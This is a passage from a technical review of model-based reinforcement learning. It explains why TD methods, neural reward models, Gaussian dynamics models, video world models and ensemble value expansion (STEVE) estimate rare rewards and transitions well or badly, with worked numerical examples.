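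This is good evidence for the approximation when data are plentiful, but little evidence about rare events. Each subsample contained an average of about 1,400 observations per possible transition, and the test averaged the values over all 64 states, so a badly estimated rare transition could have gone unnoticed.

### When temporal-difference learning needs far less data

However, an agent can value some rare events correctly without seeing them many times. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Xiaoou Cheng and Jonathan Weare compare two ways of estimating values. The Monte Carlo method averages the total rewards of complete trajectories. Least-squares TD counts individual transitions and solves the Bellman equation with the observed frequencies. Pananjady and Wainwright point out that least-squares TD with one value per state gives the plug-in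 estimate, so the comparison also tests learned models.

Cheng and Weare use a chain of n states in a row. At each step the process stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring state, with probabilities

p(i ± 1 | i) = w(i ± 1) / (2[w(i) + w(i ± 1)]), where w(i) = exp[(n − 1)/(4π) × cos(4π(i − 1)/(n − 1))]

The weight w is high at both ends and in the middle, and low in the two valleys between them. The process spends nearly all its time near the peaks and seldom crosses a valley. The two tasks are to predict how long the process takes to reach either end, state 1 or state n, and the probability that it reaches state n first.

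For a process that starts in state 2, right beside the near end, this probability falls as the chain gets longer. The formulas above give about 1 in 120 with 20 states and about 1 in 3.6 million with 80. The number of trajectories that Monte Carlo needs is proportional to the inverse of this probability, so it grows exponentially with n. The trajectories also become exponentially long. But no single step is rare, because a move from any state between the ends to a given neighbour has a probability of at least 1/[2(1 + e)], or about 13%, however long the chain is.

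Cheng and Weare sampled starting states uniformly from those between the ends, gave least-squares TD 10n³ single transitions, where n is the number of states, and repeated each experiment 30,000 times. In both tasks, the relative variance of least-squares TD for a fixed amount of data grew more slowly than n³, while that of Monte Carlo grew exponentially with n. With 80 states, least-squares TD gets 5.1 million transitions, and their variance formula implies a relative standard error of roughly 6% for its prediction from state 2. Monte Carlo would need about 900 million complete trajectories from that state to match that error.

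They prove that the relative variance grows no faster than n³ under three conditions. First, every state must receive at least a fixed fraction of an equal share of the samples. Second, the transitions whose probability stays above a fixed threshold as n grows must connect all the states. Third, the probability of a direct jump between two states must fall quickly with the number of those transitions separating them. Their theory describes the limit of many independent samples, but it matched their experiments well at the sizes they tested.

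The first condition is hard to meet. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting states from the chain's own long-run distribution, which is roughly what an agent does when it follows its policy, few samples came from the valleys. The error grew exponentially with n, and at 80 states the equations usually had no unique solution. The efficiency also depends on solving the equations directly. Cheng and Weare note that standard online TD, which updates its estimates one transition at a time, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

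### Many ordinary steps or one rare step

Based on the simulation lemma, we would expect failure on this chain, because episodes are exponentially long and a small probability error could recur an exponential number of times. The bound covers any error of a given size, but estimating probabilities from counts leads to only small absolute errors on unlikely transitions. Whether these small errors matter depends on how else the agent could reach the states those transitions lead to.

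Cheng and Weare's bound makes this precise. When all reward comes on leaving the region, the relative variance of any value estimate from M samples is, for large M, at most

(1/M) × Σ p(ℓ|k) / [μ(k) × H(k,ℓ)²]

The sum runs over all pairs of different states k and ℓ with k inside the region. μ(k) is the share of samples that start in k, and H(k,ℓ) is the probability that the process goes from k to ℓ by any route before it returns to k or leaves the region elsewhere. If a direct transition has probability 0.0001 but ordinary steps also reach the same state one time in ten, its term is only about 0.01/μ, and an agent that never sees that transition loses almost nothing.

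If the rare step is the only route, H(k,ℓ) equals p(ℓ|k) and the term becomes

1 / [μ(k) × p(ℓ|k)]

In the running example, all samples start in the same state, so μ is 1 and the term for the prize is 100, while the term for the other outcome is about 1. Dividing their sum by 50 samples and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 142%, almost the same as the 141% from the binomial formula. Least-squares TD has no advantage here because there are no intermediate steps to learn from.

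Suppose an agent can win two prizes, each with a probability of one in a million. To win the first, it must pass six stages in a row, each with probability 0.1, and a failure ends the episode. To win the second, it needs a single transition with a probability of one in a million. The agent has 5,400 samples for each prize, and it divides those for the first equally among the six stages.

| | Six steps of 0.1 | One step of 0.000001 |
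|---|---|---|
| Term in the bound for each step | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Relative standard error with 5,400 samples | 25% | 1,361% |
| Samples needed for a 25% error | about 5,400 | about 16 million |

The agent can estimate its chance of winning the first prize even if it has never won, because it has seen each stage succeed about 90 times and can multiply the frequencies. For the second prize, there is a 99.5% chance that the agent's data contain no successes, in which case it estimates the chance of winning as zero.

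This advantage disappears if the agent always has to start at the first stage. It would then reach the sixth only once in 100,000 episodes, and would need about 90 million episodes to collect the 900 samples that the table assumes for that stage. In 1/(μp), μ is small when the state is rarely visited, and p is small when the outcome is rare. A simulator that can start in any state solves the problem of rarely visited states, but rare outcomes remain just as improbable.

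Whether an event results from a single rare transition also depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state includes the wear on a machine's bearings, a failure may be the end of a long series of small, fairly common changes, and the agent can learn about these changes from worn machines that have not failed yet. If the state records only whether the machine is running, the same failure is a single rare transition, and the agent has to wait for it to happen to learn about it.

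## Why neural models drop rare rewards and rare transitions

An agent that keeps a table of counts includes a rare event in its model after seeing it once. A neural network can train on 50 visits that include a prize and still predict no prize, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

### What a network adds to counting

A tabular model estimates each state separately, using only data from that state. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so a training step that raises the predicted chance of a reward in one state also raises it in states that the network represents similarly.

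This sharing can help. Suppose an agent has pulled each of 100 similar slot machines 50 times, and each machine pays out with probability 0.01. The combined data will contain about 50 prizes, which is enough to estimate the shared probability with a relative standard error of 14%, compared with 141% for one machine alone. But if only one of the machines pays out, data from the other 99 will pull the estimate for that machine towards zero until the network learns to distinguish it from the rest.

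Learning a rare reward may barely reduce the training loss, which is averaged over all the data. Suppose the replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, of which 50 come from the state in the running example. One of these 50 ended with a prize, and no other state has paid one. A network that cannot distinguish the states would minimise its loss by giving the prize a probability of 1 in 100,000 everywhere. If it learned the observed frequency of 0.02 for this state and zero for the others, the average negative log-likelihood would fall by only 0.00008. A slight improvement on common transitions could easily reduce the loss by more. Yet learning the observed frequency would raise the state's estimated value from 0.001 to 2. If the agent draws batches of 256 transitions, the prize will appear in only about one batch in 390.

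The designer must also choose an output distribution. A table can give any probability to any outcome, but a network outputs a fixed number of values, such as a single prediction, the mean and variance of a bell curve, or a probability for each outcome on a list. Some of these formats cannot represent a rare jump, however much data the network is trained on.

### Why omitting a reward can cost less than mistiming it

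Many world models include a reward model, a network that predicts the reward at each step from the model's current state. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, argue that the usual squared-error loss makes such networks ignore sparse rewards, which are large rewards on a small number of steps. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at step 10 and nothing at any other step:

| Predicted rewards | Total squared error |
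|---|---|
| 1 at step 10 | 0 |
| 1 at step 11 | 2 |
| 0 at every step | 1 |
| 0.5 at steps 10 and 11 | 0.5 |

If a reward arrives at step 10 and the model predicts it at step 11, the prediction counts as two errors, a missing reward at step 10 and a false one at step 11. Its loss is therefore twice that of predicting no reward, although the late prediction would be far more useful for learning a policy.

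This explains why a network would avoid predicting the whole reward at a single step, but not why it would predict zero. As the last row shows, it can achieve a lower loss by dividing the reward between the possible steps. If k steps are equally likely, the best prediction is 1/k at each, which keeps the total at 1 and gives a loss of 1 − 1/k. With ten possible steps, the loss is 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero at every step. Predicting the correct total therefore reduces the squared error only slightly, so a network can come close to the lowest possible loss without learning the reward.

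Randomness in the outcome has the same effect. In the running example, always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 0.01 × 100² = 100, while predicting the true mean of 1 gives 99. In general, if a reward occurs with probability p, predicting its mean instead of zero reduces the squared error by a fraction p, so the benefit of learning a reward shrinks as it becomes rarer.

Other losses can be worse. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is 0 for any reward that occurs less than half the time. Some agents compress large rewards before training, for example by replacing a reward r ≥ 0 with ln(1 + r). If a network learns the average of these compressed rewards and the agent reverses the compression, the prediction in the running example is exp(0.01 × ln 101) − 1, or 0.047. This is about 21 times too low, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

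### Missed rewards in DreamerV3

Lee and colleagues examined DreamerV3, which learns from imagined trajectories and uses real experience only to train the world model and the reward model. Its value estimates depend entirely on predicted rewards, so a reward that the reward model fails to predict has no effect on the policy.

They tested it on four tasks:

- In RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm has to put a block in a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. Each completed task earns 300, on top of smaller rewards, typically 0 to 10 per step, for getting closer to the goal.
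- In Hand, a robotic hand turns a block to a series of orientations, each worth 300.
- In Earthmoving, a wheel loader earns large rewards for picking up rocks and dumping them into a truck.
- In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent earns 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water or mining a diamond.

In all four tasks, the reward model missed many of the sparse rewards, partly because the agent often cannot see exactly when it earns them. In Earthmoving, the agent is rewarded when the rocks touch the truck, but the cameras don't show the contact. But the reward model also missed most of the rewards in Crafter, which Lee and colleagues describe as deterministic and fully observable.

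In RoboDesk, the reward model did not reliably detect the completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In Earthmoving, the agent often dropped its rocks beside the truck. These failures don't prove that the reward model caused them, because an agent that rarely completes a task also collects few examples of its reward. Changing only the reward targets gives better evidence.

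### Spreading the reward over time

Lee and colleagues replace each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it before storing the episode in the replay buffer:

smoothed reward at t = Σᵢ fᵢ × r(t + i), for i from −L to L, with Σᵢ fᵢ = 1

The weights f can follow a bell curve (Gaussian smoothing), be equal over a fixed window (uniform smoothing), or move part of each reward to later steps only (an exponential moving average). Because the weights sum to one, smoothing moves reward through time without changing its total. With a correction for discounting, each trajectory keeps the same return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

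Smoothing rewards over time greatly reduces the squared error from small timing mistakes. With a uniform window of nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. Predicting this block one step late produces an error at only two steps, for a total squared error of 2/81, while predicting no reward gives 9/81. The late prediction's error is now less than a quarter of the error from predicting nothing, whereas without smoothing it was twice as large. Even a prediction that is four steps late has a lower error than predicting nothing.

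With smoothing, the reward model captured most of the sparse rewards. In Crafter, its detection rate improved for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached. But the scoring exaggerates this result. A prediction counted as correct if it exceeded half the target at the exact step of the reward. For an achievement, that threshold is 0.5 without smoothing. The paper's Gaussian smoothing lowers the peak of an isolated reward of 1 to about 0.13, so the threshold falls to about 0.07. The score also ignores false alarms, so a model that predicted 0.07 at every step would get a perfect score.

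The improvement in behaviour is more convincing. Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3's performance on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, although each method had only three training runs. Smoothing also helped two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the Hand task. It made little difference on standard benchmarks where rewards are easier to predict.

Lee and colleagues also tested three other explanations for the missed rewards on RoboDesk. The first was that the reward model was trained on too few examples of sparse rewards. With probability 0.5, they drew a training sequence that contained a sparse reward, and otherwise they drew uniformly from the buffer. With this sampling, the agent did better than the unmodified DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with smoothing, so the shortage of examples appears to be only part of the problem.

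This kind of oversampling is fairly safe when the agent's situation largely determines the reward, as in RoboDesk. It would fail badly in the running example. If half of each batch consisted of prizes and the rest were sampled uniformly, about 50.5% of the training examples would be prizes. The network would then learn a value of 50.5 instead of 1, unless the agent corrected for the oversampling with importance weights.

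The second explanation was that the reward model was too small, but enlarging it from four layers of 768 units to five of 1,024 and then six of 1,280 had a negligible effect.

The third factor Lee and colleagues tested was the choice of loss. They blame squared error for the missed rewards, but DreamerV3 uses a "two-hot" loss, which treats reward prediction as choosing among a list of possible values. They tried replacing it with squared error and with absolute error, both on compressed rewards. Neither solved the problem, and absolute error made performance much worse, as expected from a loss that favours the median. Smoothing the rewards helped with all three losses. The problem is therefore not specific to squared error. Any loss that scores each step separately gives the network no credit for predicting the right reward at slightly the wrong time.

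Smoothing solves only this timing problem. It doesn't help the agent estimate how often a random prize occurs, and if the agent has never won one, the data contains no such reward to smooth.

### Better reward prediction, worse play

In Crafter, the agents with Gaussian and uniform smoothing detected more rewards but played worse than the unmodified DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspect false positives, which are predicted rewards that never arrive. Both methods move part of each reward to steps before the event, so the reward model has to predict which of Crafter's many achievements the agent is about to reach.

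To test this, they compared three uniform windows for averaging rewards. The first covered only the current reward and the four before it, so the model never had to anticipate future rewards. The second covered both past and future rewards, and the third covered only the current reward and the next four. The agent performed best with the first window and worst with the third. The reward models also produced more false positives with the second and third windows than with the first. The performance ranking supports their explanation, although they did not vary false positives independently of other factors.

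A small calculation shows why false positives matter so much when rewards are rare. Let m be the share of real prizes that the reward model misses, and f the share of visits without a prize on which it predicts one. In the running example, the estimated value is

100 × [0.01 × (1 − m) + 0.99 × f]

If the model misses half of all prizes and has no false alarms (m = 0.5, f = 0), the estimate is 0.5, half the true value. If it misses none but has a false-alarm rate of 1% (m = 0, f = 0.01), the estimate is 1.99, almost twice the true value. The second error is larger because there are 99 times as many opportunities for a false alarm as for a miss.

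The effect on behaviour can be even greater, because a policy trained on predicted rewards moves towards states whose rewards the model overestimates, as with the lever that has the best record. Methods that deliberately make a world model optimistic carry the same risk.

### Averaging two outcomes into one

The model must also predict the next state, where its output format can cause a different error. The simplest neural model outputs a single next state and is trained with squared error. The optimal prediction under this loss is the mean of the possible outcomes, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. But the mean may not be a possible outcome. If a ball rolls off a ridge to the left half the time and to the right half the time, the model will predict that it stays on the ridge.

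When an outcome is rare, the mean lies close to the usual outcome. Suppose a delivery robot normally crosses a bridge in a straight line, but slides five metres sideways on ice once in 100 crossings. A model that predicts the mean will predict a five-centimetre drift on every crossing. That prediction is only five centimetres off on 99% of crossings, but in the model the robot never leaves the bridge.

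The effect of this averaging on the value estimate depends on the shape of the value function between the two outcomes. In the running example, let x = 1 stand for the end state with the prize and x = 0 for the one without. The model always predicts x = 0.01. If the agent's value function is a straight line, 100x, it gives the correct value of 1. If it is a step, with a value of 100 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, it gives 0. A neural value function need not be a straight line, and the data don't determine its value at x = 0.01, because that state never occurs. Averaging can therefore preserve a small expected reward or remove it completely.

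### Rare transitions mistaken for noise

Instead of predicting a single next state, a model can predict a mean and a noise level, commonly using a normal (Gaussian) distribution. In the running example, the best-fitting Gaussian has the correct mean of 1 and the correct standard deviation of 9.95. But a reward of 100 is almost ten standard deviations above the mean, so the model gives a reward at least that high a probability of about 10⁻²³. An agent that samples rewards from this model will practically never see the prize, but it will see many rewards between −20 and 20 that never occur in the environment.

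A model with an adjustable noise level can also treat a predictable but rare change as noise. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated robot arm that has to pass through one region before reaching a goal. The state includes a switch that changes from 0 to 1 when the arm enters the first region and then stays at 1. The arm earns nothing at the goal unless the switch is at 1.

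Each episode lasts four seconds at ten actions per second, which gives 40 transitions. At most one of them changes the switch, and in most early episodes none does. The model is a Gaussian process rather than a neural network, but the same problem arises. It predicts from the similarity between a new situation and recorded ones, and its noise level is set to make the data as likely as possible. With a somewhat higher noise level, the model treats the few switch changes as outliers, and the likelihood drops only slightly. The policy search follows the model's mean predictions, so it can fail to find any route to the reward.

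By the definitions used so far, this is mainly a rarely visited state rather than a rare outcome. The switch always changes when the arm enters the region, but the arm seldom goes there. It is therefore wrong to call the change noise, whereas the prize in the running example is random.

Kaushik and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping two buffers, one for trajectories that earned a reward and one for trajectories that earned none. They limit the second buffer to the amount of data in the first, discarding its oldest trajectories when it is full, and train the model on both. Rewarded trajectories thus make up about half the training data, however rarely they occurred. The unrewarded half records where the arm found no reward.

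Multi-DEX solved the task in fewer than 100 trials, or about seven minutes of interaction. None of the other algorithms reached similar rewards, even though the model-free ones had 2,500 trials each. But Multi-DEX also searches for new trajectories and avoids regions where its model is uncertain. No experiment tested the two buffers separately, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

The method can also lose the crucial switch change because it sorts trajectories by reward. If the arm turns on the switch but then misses the goal, the episode earns no reward, so the algorithm puts it in the buffer of ordinary trajectories and may later discard it. Even a rewarded episode contains only one switch change, so with equal buffers the change may make up just one in 80 training examples. Like every form of resampling, the method cannot work until the agent has found a reward.

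### When the model learns its own noise level

Many neural dynamics models predict a separate variance for every input. This seems better, because the model can report high noise on an icy bridge and low noise on a dry road. Such models usually train with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for an observed outcome y, predicted mean μ and predicted variance σ² is

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

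The first term penalises a high variance and the second penalises errors, but less so when the variance is high. To update the mean, training uses the gradient

(μ − y) / σ²

so it divides each error by the variance that the model itself predicts. At the same time, the variance moves towards the squared error. Where the model predicts badly, it learns a high variance, and the high variance then reduces the influence of those examples on the mean.

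Seitzer and colleagues show how serious this can be on a simple problem. They trained a network to fit the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fitted only part of the curve after ten million. None of the other optimisers and settings they tried brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

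At first the network fits roughly a straight line and sets the variance to match the errors. The curve lies above the line in some places and below it in others, so the corrections largely cancel and the network changes slowly. Once the network begins to fit one part of the curve, it lowers the variance there, which gives examples from that part more weight. The rest then have less relative weight, so their fit improves even more slowly. The weighting had the same effect as sampling points from the badly fitted region with a probability of about 0.00001, instead of the 0.001 that uniform sampling would have given.

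The likelihood itself does not favour this result. Its optimum has the correct mean everywhere, but training gets stuck before it reaches the optimum. Seitzer and colleagues therefore change the weights. Their loss, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0, this is the original likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean trains exactly as under squared error. Suppose a model has an error of 0.01 on an easy example and 1 on a hard one, and its predicted standard deviations match these errors. The size of the gradient from each is:

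| Loss | Easy example (error 0.01) | Hard example (error 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood (β = 0) | 100 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error for the mean (β = 1) | 0.01 | 1 |

They also tested the losses on two tasks where a model predicts how an object will move. In ObjectSlide, the object moves along a line, and in Fetch-PickAndPlace, a robot arm moves it in three dimensions. Changing β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 in the first task and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 in the second. The change also improved the average likelihood of the test data in both tasks.

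In ObjectSlide, the model trained with the original loss predicted most movements very accurately, but it assigned high variance to a minority instead of learning to predict them well. Seitzer and colleagues found that this minority contained the physical interactions, which were the most important part of the data. An untouched object is easy to predict, but an agent that has to move it must predict what happens on contact.

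A model can achieve a better likelihood without having learned these cases. Seitzer and colleagues also tried losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. These losses generally gave higher likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate mean predictions. A designer who compares models by likelihood alone could therefore choose the one worse at predicting where the object goes.

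β-NLL does not solve the problem in the running example, where the difficulty is outcome randomness. All 50 visits start in the same state and have the same predicted variance, so changing the weights does not alter the balance between prizes and zeros. It does change how much this state counts relative to others. With a variance of 99, the original likelihood gives it very little weight, and a larger β gives it more. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the network still has something to learn there, and a high predicted variance does not reveal this. Seitzer and colleagues accordingly leave the choice of β to the designer, though they recommend 0.5 as a starting point.

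### Video world models and success classifiers

Recent world models generate video, which avoids some of these problems. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to improve robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It starts with a video generator of about five billion parameters and trains it to predict the next frames from the robot's actions. The policy then practises in the generated video instead of the real world.

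The generator turns random noise into video, and different noise can lead to different outcomes. It can therefore show either a successful grasp or a failed one, rather than a blurred average of the two. In principle, an outcome with a probability of 1% should appear in about one video in 100. However, training minimises an average over the recorded data, so a rare outcome still contributes little to the loss.

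The video contains no rewards, so Jiang and colleagues get them from a second network, a small image classifier trained on frames labeled as success or failure. The classifier estimates the probability that a generated frame shows a completed task, and the reward is 1 if this probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The threshold does no harm when the frame clearly shows the result, but it can remove a reward entirely when the result is uncertain. Suppose the robot succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the frames look the same whether or not it has succeeded. A perfectly calibrated classifier would output 0.01, and the threshold would turn this into a reward of 0 every time. If the agent used the probability itself as the reward, the average reward would be correct.

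Missed successes also affect the policy update, which uses GRPO to compare the rewards within a group of imagined trajectories. If all the rewards are 0, there is no difference to learn from. With a true success probability of 0.01 and groups of eight, 92% of groups have only zero rewards even if the classifier is perfect, and missed successes raise that share.

Jiang and colleagues also built a denser reward model from a language model that can interpret images. It rates progress from 0 to 10 using four consecutive frames. They balanced its training data across the scores so that common ones wouldn't dominate. The policy improved faster at first with this model than with the classifier, but its final performance was similar, and generating experience took about three times as long. They used the classifier in their main experiments.

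Jiang and colleagues are mainly concerned with false successes rather than missed rewards. The world model sometimes "hallucinates" a success, showing the robot holding an object that it would have dropped in reality. Small errors accumulate as the model generates frames from its own earlier ones, so they start some imagined trajectories shortly before the critical moment of a task. They also update the world model with new data collected by the improved policy. Before this update, the success rate in the generated video sometimes kept rising while the real success rate lagged behind.

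On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate of a policy that began with one demonstration per task rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. On a real Franka arm, it rose from 51.1% to 80.0% across three tasks. But success was not rare in most of these tests. Even in the hardest group of LIBERO tasks, the initial policy succeeded 13.8% of the time, so 1,500 of its trajectories would contain about 200 successes. The results are therefore weak evidence about rewards that appear only once or twice in the data.

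Jiang and colleagues measure the quality of the generated video, the speed of the generator and the success rate of the final policy, but they do not report how many real successes their system misses. None of these measurements would reveal a consistent failure to reward one rare kind of success. The gap between imagined and real success rates wouldn't either, because hallucinated successes can offset missed ones. Lee and colleagues' count of detected achievements in Crafter is still the most direct measurement in the work described here, and it covers only rewards that their agents had earned.

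To measure the misses in a system like WoVR, researchers would need to test its two networks separately. They could show the classifier real frames of success held out from its training data and count how many it rejects. They could then give the world model the starting frames and actions of real successful attempts and count how often the generated video shows a failure. When successes are rare, small samples are again a problem. In the towel-folding task on a second robot, Jiang and colleagues trained the world model on 210 attempts, and the initial policy succeeded in 3 of 30 trials, which suggests about 20 successes in the training data. Even if the classifier recognised 20 out of 20 new successes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

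## When the variance of value targets reveals a model error

An agent cannot check its model against the true probabilities, but it can measure how much its TD targets vary. High variance can mean that the model is unreliable, or only that it correctly describes a random environment. The agent has to separate these two causes to learn about model errors from the variance.

### Splitting the variance of a target

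Suppose the agent has an ensemble of models, picks one at random and samples a TD target y from it. The law of total variance divides the variance of y into two parts:

Var(y) = average over models of Var(y | model) + variance over models of E[y | model]

The first part is outcome randomness, the spread of targets that each model predicts on its own. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes it to random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choice of actions. The second part is how much the average target differs between models. It reflects model uncertainty and is zero if all models predict the same average.

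Take the running example after 50 visits with one prize. The agent can build an ensemble with the bootstrap. For each member, it draws 50 records at random from its 50 visits, with replacement, and fits a table of counts to them. Some of these samples contain the prize several times and others not at all:

| Prizes in a member's sample | Share of members | Member's value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 0 |
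| One | 37.2% | 2 |
| Two | 18.6% | 4 |
| Three or more | 7.8% | 6 or more |

Across the ensemble, the target is 100 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, so its total variance is 100² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196. The members' estimated probabilities have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98/50 = 0.000392. Disagreement between members therefore accounts for 100² × 0.000392 = 3.9 of the total, and outcome randomness accounts for the remaining 192.

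The square root of the disagreement is about 2, the same as the standard error that the counting formula gives for the value estimate if the agent uses its observed frequency of 0.02. The estimated value is 2 and the true value is 1, so the disagreement gives the agent a fair idea of how wrong its estimate might be.

An agent that monitors the total variance can hardly tell a well-supported model from a poorly supported one, because the total stays the same however much data the agent has. If the agent saw 100 prizes in 5,000 visits, the total would still be 196 (a standard deviation of 14), but the disagreement would fall to 0.04. After n visits, the disagreement is only 1/n of the total.

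A Bayesian agent can compute the disagreement from its posterior distribution instead of an ensemble. If it starts with one fictitious count for each outcome, the variance of the prize's probability after one prize in 50 is 2 × 50/(52² × 53), and the disagreement is 7.0. This is larger than the bootstrap's 3.9 mainly because the fictitious count raises the prize count from one to two. *EUBRL* (2025) proves that this kind of uncertainty shrinks at least as fast as 1/n and no faster than 1/n², up to constant factors.

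*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the expected squared TD error, rather than the target variance, into two terms. The first is the variance of the target, and the second is the squared distance between the current value estimate and the average target. If the estimate in the running example is 0, this gives 99 + 1 = 100 under the true probabilities. The paper calls the second term epistemic, but it can be zero when the estimate is wrong. If an agent trains on its 50 records until its estimate settles at 2, the estimate equals the average target in those records, so the second term computed from them is zero even though the true value is 1.

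### Choosing how far to trust the model

An agent can use the disagreement to decide how much of a TD target should come from the model. In model-based value expansion, the method by Feinberg and colleagues, the agent rolls the model forward H steps before it uses its value estimate. The longer this horizon, the more the discount factor shrinks the error in that estimate. If the model is perfect and the value estimate is equally biased everywhere, the squared error of the target is multiplied by γ²ᴴ. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step rollout removes about 18% of the squared error.

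But every step the model predicts also adds error, so the best horizon depends on the task. Buckman and colleagues note that Feinberg and colleagues used ten steps for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but only three for Walker2d, a simulated walker. A single horizon may also be wrong for much of a task, because a model can be accurate in familiar states and poor elsewhere.

Buckman and colleagues therefore let the horizon vary from one transition to the next. Their algorithm, stochastic ensemble value expansion (STEVE), uses separate ensembles of dynamics models, reward functions and value functions. In their experiments, each ensemble has four members. The algorithm computes each target as follows:

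1. Starting from the observed next state, each dynamics model predicts a trajectory of H steps under the current policy.
2. Each reward function predicts the rewards along every trajectory, and each value function estimates the value of every state on it.
3. For each horizon from 0 to H, STEVE combines the members in all possible ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions of the target. It computes their mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ².
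4. It averages the means over all horizons, giving each a weight proportional to 1/σᵢ², and trains the value functions towards the result.

Suppose an agent has just moved to the state in the running example, with no reward on the way and no discounting. Its value functions are early in training, and their estimates have a mean of 20 and a variance of 100. Its reward functions' predictions have a mean of 2 and the same variance as the bootstrap models, 3.9. The model-based target then gets 96% of the weight, and the combined target is 2.7. This is much closer to the true value of 1 than the 20 that ordinary TD learning would use.

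The weights come from a standard statistical result, that the expected squared error of a weighted average is its squared bias plus its variance. If the candidate targets are independent, the variance is Σwᵢ²σᵢ², and weights proportional to 1/σᵢ² minimise it. Independence is doubtful, since targets for neighbouring horizons share most of their predicted rewards. Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the bias, so they left it out. An error common to all members therefore does not reduce a target's weight.

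"Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion" also states that STEVE works only with deterministic environments and policies. Each dynamics model predicts one next state and each reward function predicts one reward, so the spread of the 64 targets reflects disagreement between ensemble members and no randomness in outcomes. STEVE keeps these two kinds of variance separate only by assuming that outcomes aren't random.

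### A chain with a faulty model

Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a chain of states numbered 0 to 100. The only action moves the agent one state forward. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives +100. They compared three ways of estimating the states' values: ordinary TD learning, value expansion with a fixed horizon, and STEVE. The two model-based methods used eight models and eight value functions.

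According to the paper, the true value of state i is i. The printed rewards make it i + 1, because an agent in state i makes 99 − i moves with a reward of −1 each and then one move with a reward of 100. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between methods much.

With a perfect model, fixed-length expansion and STEVE both needed about a fifth as many samples as TD learning. Buckman and colleagues then tested both with a faulty model that jumped to a random state on 10% of steps. Fixed-length expansion diverged, while STEVE still converged to the correct values about twice as fast as TD learning.

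These errors are easy to detect because the eight models jump independently. The chance that at least one jumps on a given step is 57%. If one model lands 50 states away from the other seven, the average target shifts by about 6, but the variance rises by about 270. STEVE then gives less weight to that horizon and more to horizons whose targets still agree.

The models in this test were not learned, and their faults were invented transitions that differed from one rollout to the next. In a learned ensemble whose training data lacks a rare event, all the members will tend to make the same mistake. The chain test therefore shows that inverse-variance weights can protect an agent from errors that vary between models, but it provides little evidence about transitions that all the models leave out.

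### Results on control tasks

Buckman and colleagues also added STEVE to DDPG, a model-free algorithm that learns a value function and a deterministic policy. They tested the combination on simulated control tasks, with four runs per experiment, and it learned faster than DDPG alone on many of them. On the four hardest tasks, three with humanoid robots and one with a two-legged walker on rough ground, it was the only method to make significant progress within five million frames.

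Buckman and colleagues then replaced the inverse-variance weights with other schemes, running each variant only twice. One variant used an ensemble with a fixed horizon, one weighted all horizons equally, and two used weights that decayed with the horizon at a fixed rate. All four learned quickly at first but later fell behind plain DDPG. From this, they conclude that the gains come from the weights and not just from using more networks.

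Another variant accounted for correlations between candidate targets. The paper's main text groups it with the variants that performed worse, but a footnote reports that ignoring the correlations slightly reduced performance in early experiments. With two runs per variant, it's hard to tell which result is right.

On most tasks, STEVE gave about half the weight to targets that used the model. On Humanoid, one of the four hardest tasks, it stopped using the model almost immediately and gave nearly all the weight to the horizon of 0, where the target is just the average of four value functions. Some of the improvement there may come from this averaging, and the paper does not describe a variant that uses an ensemble of value functions without a model. However, a longer horizon improved STEVE's sample efficiency even though the Humanoid model had large errors, which suggests that the model was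 still useful.

In a separate three-run comparison of computing time, STEVE learned faster than DDPG on both tasks tested. Its final reward was higher on Humanoid and similar on the other task.

These experiments test whether an agent learns faster when it gives less weight to uncertain predictions. They do not measure how often high variance coincides with a model error, and none of the tasks has a random outcome like the prize in the running example.

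### False alarms in random environments

When outcomes are random, target variance can be high even if the model is perfect. Suppose an agent has four exact copies of the true model in the running example and samples one outcome from each. In 96% of cases, all four samples are 0 and their variance is 0. In nearly all the others, one sample is 100 and the variance is 1,875. Inverse-variance weighting would give the same perfect model full weight in the first case and almost none in the second.

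Deterministic models avoid this false alarm but cause another problem. *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple test. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves one unit left or right at each step. The episode ends with a reward when the agent is more than five units from the start, and each step before that carries a penalty. In one version the moves are exact, and in the other each move includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

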